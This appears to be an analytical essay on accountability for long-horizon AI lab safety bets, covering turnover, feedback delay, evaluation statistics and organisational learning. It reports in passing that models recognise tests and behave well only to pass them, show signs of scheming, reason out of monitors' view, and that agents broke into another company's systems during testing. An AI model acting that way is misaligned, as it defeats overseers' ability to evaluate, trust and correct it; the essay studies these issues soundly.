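# Staff turnover, feedback delay and accountability for long-horizon safety bets in AI labs

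## What a long-horizon safety bet is and what accountability for it requires

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, make a *safety bet* when they commit staff, computing power or reputation to one strategy for making AI safe before anyone can know whether it works. Some safety ideas succeed or fail within weeks, but a long-horizon bet concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and years may pass before anyone can judge it. Meanwhile, researchers change jobs, leaders come and go, and managers merge or dissolve teams. Accountability for a long-horizon bet concerns who must then explain the choice, to whom, and with what at stake.

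### A bet from 2024 to 2028

Suppose that in January 2024 a lab backs a proposal from one of its senior researchers to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is deceiving its user. The lab gives her eight people and a share of its computing power for four years, and it announces the project publicly. Her proposal sets a test for January 2028, when the detector should catch at least 90 of 100 deceptions that colleagues have planted in the lab's strongest model.

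In October 2025 she leaves to found a company. In May 2026 the lab merges her team into a larger research group with a new name. In 2027 the head of that group rewrites the goal, so that the detector has to "provide useful signals" to the people who review models before release. In January 2028 the detector catches 60 of the 100. The bet has failed by the 2024 goal of 90, which nobody left in the group remembers, but it has arguably succeeded by the 2027 goal, since 60 catches are of some use to a reviewer.

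The *verdict* on a bet is evidence strong enough for a fair observer to say that the bet has succeeded or failed. *Feedback delay* is the time between making the bet and receiving its verdict, here 48 months. *Tenure* is how long a person stays in a job or at an organization. The researcher stayed for 21 of the 48 months, so the bet ran without her for the remaining 27. (The matching figure for a group of employees is the *retention rate*, the share still at the organization after a stated period.) A *reorganization* is a change in which team or leader is responsible for a piece of work, with or without departures; the merger of May 2026 would have been one even if she had stayed. *Institutional memory* is the part of past members' knowledge that an organization can still use, whether it is held in people, records or routines. Walsh and Ungson's 1991 definition, quoted in *Understanding Organizational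 Memory*, also requires that the stored information can bear on present decisions, which excludes a proposal in a folder that nobody opens.

Most of this case is realistic. OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026 as its head of safety left, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Three years earlier, OpenAI had given a new team four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it called that team its "chief basic research bet" and said it would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

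Safety teams do both short-term and long-term work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's team on catastrophic risks monitors the reasoning that models write out before they answer, studies what happens inside models, tests them for dangerous abilities, and increasingly builds its methods into Google's products. Anthropic's *Research*, an overview of that lab's teams, lists separate groups for alignment (keeping future models helpful, honest and harmless), interpretability (understanding how models work internally) and risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Another Anthropic team works on resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Researchers can test a defence against jailbreaks on current models, but they have to use stand-ins to test a method for supervising systems far more capable than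 any that exist.

AI labs themselves describe some of their safety work as bets. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) named three "big bets", including one on interpretability, where the team had lately concentrated on sparse autoencoders. These tools split a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that a person can read them. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar had reported that the tools gave mostly negative results on practical tasks and that the team had moved most of its effort elsewhere. Two of the three people who had described the bet were still there to report how it went, whereas the invented lab has nobody in that position.

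### What has to be in place for someone to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The word often means little more than good conduct, and Bovens narrowed it so that he could check whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable.

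Scholars had disagreed about whether that last element belongs in the definition. Bovens kept it because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being answerable from volunteering information. He interpreted consequences broadly, to include praise and bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

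Publication alone does not meet this standard. Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders was candid, but its readers could not make the team answer questions and could do little to the team if they disliked what they read. Whether the team was accountable for the bet depends on what its own managers could ask and do, which a blog post does not show. It is also unsettled who should be asking. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning, left it to future work to determine who belongs in the forum and why the actor owes that forum an account.

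Suppose the invented lab's board of directors is the forum, and it takes up the detector in February 2028. The board can write to the researcher who proposed the detector, and she may well reply, but she no longer owes the board an answer. The head of the merged group does owe one. He can say how the detector performs, but he cannot justify a choice he did not make; at best he can pass on reasons he has heard from others. Bovens ties the duty to explain to the actor's own conduct, but now that the researcher has left, the duty falls on someone who did not make the decision.

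If nobody kept the 2024 proposal, the board can still question and judge the work, but it too has nothing to judge it against. Its members see 60 catches out of 100 and a goal of producing useful signals, so they have no reason to object. They cannot ask why the threshold of 90 disappeared because they do not know it existed. Board members also leave, and then neither side remembers the promise. Coeckelbergh (2019) makes a similar point about AI software in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. Many developers work on such software at different stages and sometimes in different companies, so investigators cannot attribute responsibility without a record of who did what and when.

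Imposing consequences on someone requires some hold over them. Until October 2025, managers could promote the researcher, cut her budget or give her project to someone else. After that they could do none of these things, and the hold that remained was mostly her reputation. Courts can still hold people to account after they leave a post. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. But courts apply detailed legal standards, and it is not illegal to make an honest research bet that fails.

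Punishing the researcher would achieve little anyway. Bovens finds several purposes for accountability, including democratic control and preventing abuses of power. The one that fits a research bet best is learning, where regular accounts give people information about their own record and make them reflect on it. The invented lab has paid for four years of evidence about a method, and it wastes much of that evidence if the people who receive the verdict cannot compare it with the reasons for the bet. The researcher, too, may be choosing methods for her new company without ever hearing that the old method caught 60 out of 100.

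### Many hands, and more of them each year

Even in January 2024, with everyone still present, the board would have struggled to say whose bet it was. The researcher proposed the method, her manager approved it, one executive granted the computing power and another announced the project. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands". Because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He defended a personal idea of responsibility, which depends on whether each individual's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and whether they could have done otherwise.

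Turnover divides responsibility for a bet over time as well as across the company. If each of those four posts turns over once before 2028, eight people will have had a part in the bet and none will have seen all of it. Bovens describes how new members of a committee or department in a public body conform to its existing practices, add some ideas of their own, and often leave before those ideas take effect or before it becomes obvious that they did not work. The organization's conduct then results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that finding the people who designed a faulty organization is difficult for the same reason, since many people shaped the design over a long period and some of them have left.

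Each of the eight also has an excuse. Those who left can say the plan was sound when they passed it on, and so deny that they caused the failure. Those who arrived later can say they inherited the plan, and so deny that they chose it. If both excuses are accepted, no one is responsible. Thompson makes the same objection to a similar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because anyone who accepts it from one person may have to accept it from all the others.

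His solution is to describe the outcome more narrowly. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, investigators might not have found any individual who caused all the environmental harm, but they had a better chance of finding the people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, "the bet failed" is too broad to attribute to anyone at the invented lab, but "the new head dropped the threshold of 90 without telling the board" describes one act by one person who could have done otherwise.

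Ignorance excuses people only if it is not negligent. Thompson argues that some faults are common enough in organizations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. Staff departures surely belong in this category. An executive who approves a four-year project without assigning anyone to keep track of its original goal cannot plausibly claim to be surprised when that goal is lost.

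### The person and the organization

The lab itself still exists in 2028, so a forum can hold the organization to account. Bovens calls this corporate accountability, and its advantage is that the forum does not have to work out which official did what. A court can question the company about a commitment from 2024, and impose a penalty if the law provides one, whoever now works there. His other forms of accountability depend on particular people. The person at the top may answer for everyone, any member may have to answer for the whole organization, or each may answer for their own contribution. Bovens considers the last of these, individual accountability, by far the most adequate morally because it judges each person by what they did. It is also the form that departures damage most, because a new chief executive can answer for a predecessor's promise but not for the predecessor's reasons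 for making it.

So a lab can remain accountable for a bet after everyone behind it has stopped being accountable. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts penalties against organizations but objects to holding only the organization responsible. Doing so either blames all its members equally or excuses them all, and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms. His example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission reported a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", but it did not identify which agents had failed to share the information, which anyone redesigning the offices involved would need to know. If the invented lab records in 2028 only that the method underperformed, its next safety team will learn similarly little about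 who did what.

Thompson separates responsibility, which is contributing to an outcome, from accountability, which is having to answer for it, and he wants the two to match. In the invented lab they no longer match, because the new head has to answer for a choice he had no part in, while the departed researcher who contributed to it does not. Thompson proposes that an organization give named overseers a continuing duty to monitor how it works and to make or recommend changes, so that after a later failure everyone knows who should have acted. This duty can attach to an office, so a successor can take it on with the post. Thompson concedes that overseers need independence from the people they watch but also need detailed knowledge, which comes largely from experience inside the organization and friendships with colleagues. That knowledge will already be scarce where few people stay long.

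Accountability also depends on what the forum judges. Outcome accountability means judging people by how things turned out, which for the detector cannot begin before 2028. Process accountability means judging them by how well they made the decision, including the evidence they had and the alternatives they considered. The board could have reviewed the process in January 2024, with all four people in the room. It would have learned whether the proposal was well argued, but not whether it was right.

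## How long it takes to show that a safety strategy has failed

If the detector had caught all 100 planted deceptions in January 2028, the lab would have beaten its 2024 goal but still not known whether the detector does its job. Colleagues invented those deceptions, so the test covers only tricks they thought of. The lab wanted protection against models that deceive people for reasons of their own, and in 2024 the researcher had no such model to practise on.

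### Why the evidence comes late

Most long-horizon bets share this problem, because the models that stand in for future ones may be too weak to teach researchers much. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, according to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement by the lab's interpretability team, recommends that researchers usually wait when the available stand-ins are very limited. That is reasonable advice for a team with little time, but it means that researchers cannot find out whether some bets have worked until the future models exist.

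Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with recognizing a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Even that figure may be too low, since the subtraction only partly solved the problem. Without this step, anyone who had bet on Sonnet 4.5's training method could have taken the 0% as proof that it had worked.

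Anthropic treats the problem as unsolved. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### What 10,000 clean runs can show

Even with a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use, rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose a lab gives a model 10,000 tasks on which it could do serious harm, and it never does any. Let p be the chance of a failure on a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the lab can ask how high p could be before that chance drops below 5%:

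(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs the rule of three. For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03%. If customers then run the model a million times a day, the test result is compatible with up to 300 serious failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the lab cannot infer that from the test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the lab would need 3 million clean runs, and for one failure a year it would need about 1.1 billion.

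A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that a strategy is good rather than lucky. A strategy that fails once in 100,000 runs would fail ten times a day at the same level of use, but it has about a 90% chance of passing the 10,000-run test. If the lab's strategy passes, someone who initially thought it equally likely to be this one or one that never fails should be only about 52.5% confident that it never fails.

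These figures are too optimistic because they assume independent runs. In practice the 10,000 runs might consist of 100 scenarios with 100 repeats each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, so the lab has tested only 100 situations and the bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Repeats that are only partly correlated also raise the bound substantially. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 repeats and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3,300 failures a day.

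Dependence also changes the pattern of failures in use. An average of 300 failures a day could mean no failures for months and then tens of thousands in one afternoon, when many users hit the same trigger. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones. That assumption fails if the model recognizes tests, and running more tests of the same kind will not fix the problem. The count can't safely be applied to the next model either, because that model may fail in new ways.

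### Four routes to a verdict

A safety strategy's failure can become evident in at least four ways. A system in use may do what the strategy was supposed to prevent. A result that someone predicted may not appear by the predicted date. Researchers may get a negative result, for example when a method does worse than a simpler one on a task that matters. Or a method that worked on older systems may not work on newer, more capable ones.

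A safety strategy's failure in use is the hardest evidence to dismiss, but it harms someone. Negative research results do much less harm and can come years earlier, though people can dispute what the experiment tested. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into readable features, is a well-documented example of a negative result.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

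Interest in sparse autoencoders grew after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. In a 2024 progress update, the Google DeepMind interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and do more basic science on them. For much of that year, the team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity and how few features they needed to do it. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant for safety. Google DeepMind later concluded that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, the team had learned little about whether the tools would deliver what it hoped for.

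The team could, however, immediately check whether sparse autoencoders already made something new possible, as they should if they were ever going to help with ambitious tasks such as catching a deceptive model. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. They compared a detector built from a few readable features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's raw internal activity. They expected the feature-based detector to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

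The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features handled familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

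Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several other practical tasks had gone badly, technical defects had come to light, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovering things nobody was looking for.

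I think Nanda's position is stronger, because it does not depend on the disputed experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched the tools' apparent successes on several detection tasks using simple alternatives. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so it is not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. So far, these tools have not transformed interpretability as hoped. They may still have narrower uses, and Smith and colleagues warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix.

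The team then made a wider change of direction. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and now preferred work that researchers could check against concrete tasks on current systems. The team blamed itself for part of the earlier delay, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" in how it measured progress. The comparison with linear probes did not depend on any breakthrough in AI, so the team could probably have got the disappointing result months earlier.

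### Interpretability by 2027

A dated prediction should be easier to judge if it says what would count as a miss. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that understanding of AI models was falling behind their power. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*).

As of early December 2026, nobody can say that Anthropic has missed this goal. The company has four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost thirteen months if it means before the year ends. "Reliably" and "most" are just as vague. Readers might disagree about whether a tool that finds 60% of the problems researchers already know about is good enough, since it could still miss problems nobody has found.

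Meanwhile the research behind the goal has changed. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

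This looks like a negative verdict on the old agenda, but the evidence for that is weak. Lindsey explains the change largely by urgent demand, since Anthropic needs people to investigate recent incidents and to monitor models more closely. A team can leave a promising long-term project because a more pressing one has come up. The new work may even be closer to the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems and did not require a full understanding of the model. So Anthropic could meet the goal with methods other than those it was backing in 2025, and people would then disagree about whether the original bet had paid off. At least Anthropic has published the change and its reasons, and Amodei is still there to answer questions. (OpenAI's four-year deadline for Superalignment also falls in 2027, but that team no longer exists.)

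Another Anthropic goal was a clearer prediction. The company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. On 19 February 2026, it undertook that by 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. The method would target the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of success and completed the goal on 6 October. Staff compared an automated system with the bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the comparison and deadline in advance, so an outsider knows what evidence to ask for.

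### Learning by release

The strategy of *iterative deployment* depends on failures in use. A company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its safety framework. These published rules set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He resigned and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

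Robinson objected that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", a remark that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. He added that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. He pointed to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing. Several reviews have since examined that episode.

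The first half of the argument is close to true by definition, because a company that fixes problems after finding them has to have problems to find. The second half matters more. If each failure does more harm than the last, at some point the harm will outweigh what the company learns, and a company that learns only from failures will find out where that point was only after passing it.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Engineers can design backups for a reactor because they know a good deal about how reactors fail, but Robinson himself thinks that AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary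 of his essay, reports that he also doubts whether current safety tests can identify a model's real intentions. His proposal seems strongest for containment, where a second barrier around a test environment helps even if nobody understands why a model would try to leave.

OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson told Reuters. The company also said that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) described the company slowing work on its most advanced models in August because of safety concerns. That slowdown followed the summer's failures, and Robinson objects to that order of events. The better evidence for OpenAI is a model called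 Astra. According to Constantin, the company shelved Astra's launch in the week of Robinson's essay because the model had failed its internal safety tests, so the tests worked before the public was involved.

There is also a serious case for learning by release. The rule of three depends on the number of trials, and a million real runs in a day provide as many as a hundred tests of 10,000 runs. Users bring situations that no tester imagined, and a model doing real work has no test to recognize. If failures are going to happen anyway, it is better to have them while systems are weak. But learning by release only works if somebody notices the failures, since an undetected harmful run counts as a clean one. It also requires that small failures give warning of large ones.

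In a March 2025 post on safety, OpenAI defended its gradual approach of using current systems to learn how to make the next ones safe. The post described the company's caution over GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as the product of an older way of thinking. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He considered the release to be iterative deployment already, because OpenAI published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. Six years after the release, the company and one of the people who worked on it disagreed about which strategy OpenAI had been following.

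It is hard to say what would conclusively show whether iterative deployment has worked. After any incident short of a catastrophe, OpenAI can say that it found and fixed a problem, as the strategy promises, while critics can call the same incident the failure they predicted. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by stating in advance how serious a failure would have to be for it to abandon the approach.

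### Whether faster progress shortens the wait

Rapid progress in AI might solve part of the problem by letting researchers find out sooner whether a safety strategy works. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for its change of direction. Current models show signs of scheming, recognize when they are being tested and sometimes pretend to share their developers' goals, so researchers can study behaviour they could previously only speculate about. They can also train a model to have a hidden goal and check whether a colleague's method finds it.

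The delays in the cases above vary widely:

| Bet | Made | Evidence so far | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: find jailbreaks as well as its bug bounty does | February 2026 | Goal met, October 2026 | 7½ months |
| Google DeepMind: sparse autoencoders as a main goal | 2024 | Negative results, March 2025 | About a year |
| Anthropic: detect most model problems by 2027 | April 2025 | Research agenda changed, no verdict | 19 months so far |
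| OpenAI: learn by release | 2019, on Brundage's account | Serious failures in summer 2026, verdict in dispute | About 7 years |

After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees", according to Bot Mutiny. Someone who stayed that long could have seen either of the top two bets in the table through from start to finish. If Brundage is right about GPT-2, OpenAI adopted learning by release about four years before Robinson arrived, so he could not have seen that bet through from the start. Brundage was there in 2019 but left before the summer of 2026. The table probably makes verdicts look faster than they usually are, because labs still waiting for a result have nothing to publish.

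The quick verdicts are also about existing models. A method that loses to a simple classifier today is a poor candidate for supervising much stronger systems, so researchers can drop it early. Success today is weaker evidence about the future, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Faster progress therefore speeds up the discovery that a method has failed much more than it speeds up confirmation that a method will keep working.

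A safety strategy that works can also stop working as models improve. Several labs monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring may have worked well on the older models, and it still catches some problems in the new ones. If it does fail, it will probably fail gradually, with no single date on which anyone has to announce the failure.

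Learning sooner that a safety strategy has failed may not help if the failure appears in the strongest systems. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, spoke in a personal capacity in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He expects better grading of models' work during training to help for the next few generations, but gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. On the current trajectory, he sees a one in three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If he is right, the results of some of today's bets could be known before the people who made them have changed jobs, but a lab that learns of the failure from such a system may have no chance to try another method.

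## How delayed feedback misleads organizations

While a lab waits to learn whether a long-horizon bet worked, its quicker projects keep producing results, and its managers have to work out which of their past decisions led to those results. If they misjudge how long each kind of work takes, they may credit the wrong decision and cut the work that was helping.

The conference paper *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes a simulated manager who can make this mistake. The three published a journal version, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, in 2009. Their running example is a factory manager who divides workers' time among production, maintenance and process improvement (finding better ways to do the work). Production raises output almost immediately, maintenance takes longer to have an effect, and process improvement takes longest.

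### A simulated manager with the wrong delay

In each period the manager divides 100 units of staff time among three activities. Let A_j(t) be the amount she gives to activity j in period t, and let T_j be the number of periods before that work has any effect. The work that counts towards results in period t, EA_j(t), is then whatever she ordered T_j periods earlier:

EA_j(t) = A_j(t − T_j)

The payoff, PF, combines the three activities:

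PF(t) = EA₁(t)^(1/2) × EA₂(t)^(1/3) × EA₃(t)^(1/6)

She does best by dividing staff time in proportion to the exponents, into 50, 33.3 and 16.7 units, which gives a payoff of 36.37. The problem is deliberately easy. It has a single best allocation, and the payoff falls smoothly on every side of it. She has 240 periods to learn, or 20 years if a period is a month, and the factory doesn't change in that time.

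She sees every payoff immediately and without error, but she has to guess the delays. Her guess for activity j is τ_j, so she credits today's payoff to A_j(t − τ_j). Suppose process improvement takes 12 months to work and she believes it takes three. In December she credits the factory's output to September's improvement work, when it reflects the work of the previous December.

The manager learns from these payoffs by one of four rules. Under reinforcement, she puts more into whatever she was doing before a high payoff and gradually forgets older payoffs. Under myopic search, she tries small random changes and drifts towards any that beat the recent average. Under correlation, she checks whether the payoff rose or fell along with each activity and shifts staff accordingly. Under regression, the most sophisticated rule, she already knows the form of the payoff equation and uses all her past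 data to estimate the exponents. Under every rule, she experiments less once experiments stop bringing improvements.

| Learning rule | Payoff with no delays (% of best) | Periods until she settles | Percentage points lost per period of misjudged delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 99.7 | 41 | 2.6 |
| Correlation | 99.8 | 58 | 1.8 |
| Myopic search | 97.4 | 86 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement | 93.8 | 52 | 0.7 |

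With no delays, all four rules came close to the best payoff. The effect of the most important activity was then delayed by up to 16 periods, while the manager went on believing that it was immediate. As the delay grew, every rule ended up doing worse than picking an allocation at random and never changing it, which earns 74.5% of the best payoff on average.

The last column of the table comes from 3,000 further runs with different values for the true delay, the manager's belief about it and other settings. The regression rule lost the most per period of error but still had the highest average payoff in those runs, at 84.5% of the best. Myopic search had the lowest, at 62.8%.

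Rahmandad and colleagues report in the 2009 article that all four rules reliably find the best allocation when the delays are short and the manager judges them correctly. A long delay can cause trouble even if she knows about it. Today's payoff may correctly show that she should have moved people into maintenance three months ago, but she has changed the allocation since then, so the lesson may no longer apply. In the 3,000 runs, each extra period of true delay lowered the performance of the correlation rule by about 1.7 points, even with the size of the misjudgment held constant.

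Most worryingly, the manager often settled on a poor allocation and stopped looking. For example, a manager might expect process improvement to work in three months when it needs a year. She moves people off the production line to work on improvements, and output falls. Output is still down after three months, so she decides that the programme has failed and moves them back. Output rises at once, which seems to confirm her judgment. She cuts improvement and maintenance further until breakdowns begin to offset the extra production. Any change she then tries seems to make things worse, so she concludes that she has found the best balance. Under the correlation and myopic rules, a larger error about the delay made the manager slightly more likely to settle.

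The simulated manager never questions her belief about the delay. The authors concede that a sensible real manager might, but they doubt that it would be easy. Researchers took decades to agree on the length of the delay in capital investment, and a manager who has stopped experimenting sees no evidence of how much better she could be doing.

### What people did in the same position

*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023) reports two experiments in which people managed a simulated service firm. A short conference paper, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, appears to describe the first. Participants recruited online chose how much to pay staff and how to organize their work. Two strategies were workable. One kept labour cheap and tasks simple, and it produced profits quickly. The other involved training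 staff and paying them well, which reduced profits at first but was eventually 50% more profitable.

The experimenters randomly assigned people to short or long delays and to profits with or without random noise. Each participant practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters each and then chose a final strategy, with a reward for finding the one that was best in the long term. Of 859 recruits, 249 passed the screening and finished attentively.

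Long delays moved people's final choices towards cheap labour, and most participants ended up near that strategy. In the regression for final performance, the coefficient on long delays was −3,448, more than three times its standard error. That number is hard to convert into a share of profits because the conference paper gives no units and the regression includes an interaction between delay and noise. The regression, which included age, education and income, accounted for only 7% of the variation in performance, so people facing the same delays still performed very differently. Noise reduced performance only when delays were short.

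Experienced managers also drifted towards quick returns. Rahmandad and Gary found that delay and uncertainty led people to stay with whatever strategy they had believed in beforehand, which can counteract this drift. Managers were more confident in those beliefs than other participants, so they did worse when the simulated firm worked differently from what they expected. Experience may therefore be least useful to the leaders of a safety programme when new AI systems behave differently from the ones they learned on.

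### Why prevention earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and describes a "capability trap". People under pressure to produce more skip maintenance, training and improvement work. Output rises straight away, because a machine that misses its maintenance usually keeps running for a while. When machines start to break down, repairs leave staff even less time for prevention.

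When feedback is delayed, managers can easily mistake skipped training and improvement work for extra effort. In one example, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers find two by taking fewer breaks and the other four by quietly dropping training and improvement. The manager sees the extra output and concludes that each worker had been wasting six hours a week, when the true figure was two. Months later, the lack of training and improvement lowers output, but she decides that the workers are slacking again and presses them harder.

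The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company. Most of the organizations in the study rewarded people more for rescuing projects at the last minute than for preventing the crisis, and one project leader said he had been promoted that way himself. Staff also had reason to hide problems. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting "the liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would come out first.

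Safety teams at AI labs probably face a similar problem. If a team removes a dangerous behaviour before release, users see a model that works normally, just as they would if the behaviour had never existed. A colleague who contains a public incident, by contrast, has a visible result to show.

Two companies made progress by letting staff experience the delay in advance. One was Du Pont, a chemicals company, which was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants were running less of the time. A team there turned a simulation of the problem into a game in which players run a plant and watch costs rise before they fall. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants without it. The company did not assign plants to the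 programme at random, so better managers may explain some of the difference.

At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers had seen the same thing happen in the game, and they carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. The staff had known for years how to fix at least one of their expensive problems, but believed they had no time to do it.

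### A lab that expects research to pay off after one year

Suppose an AI lab has 40 safety staff. Some make quick fixes, such as updating a filter to stop a new jailbreak, which help in the same year. The others work on a research programme whose results arrive three years later. With two equally important activities, a simplified version of the factory equation gives the lab's safety output in year t:

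output = √(quick-fix staff in year t × research staff in year t − 3)

For years the lab has had 32 people on quick fixes and 8 on research, for an output of √(32 × 8) = 16. An even split would eventually raise this to √(20 × 20) = 20. In year 1 the director makes that change, but she expects research to pay off after one year. By year 2 output has dropped to 12.6, so in year 3 she moves 12 people back to quick fixes.

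| Year | Quick-fix staff | Research staff | Research staff three years earlier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 16.0 |
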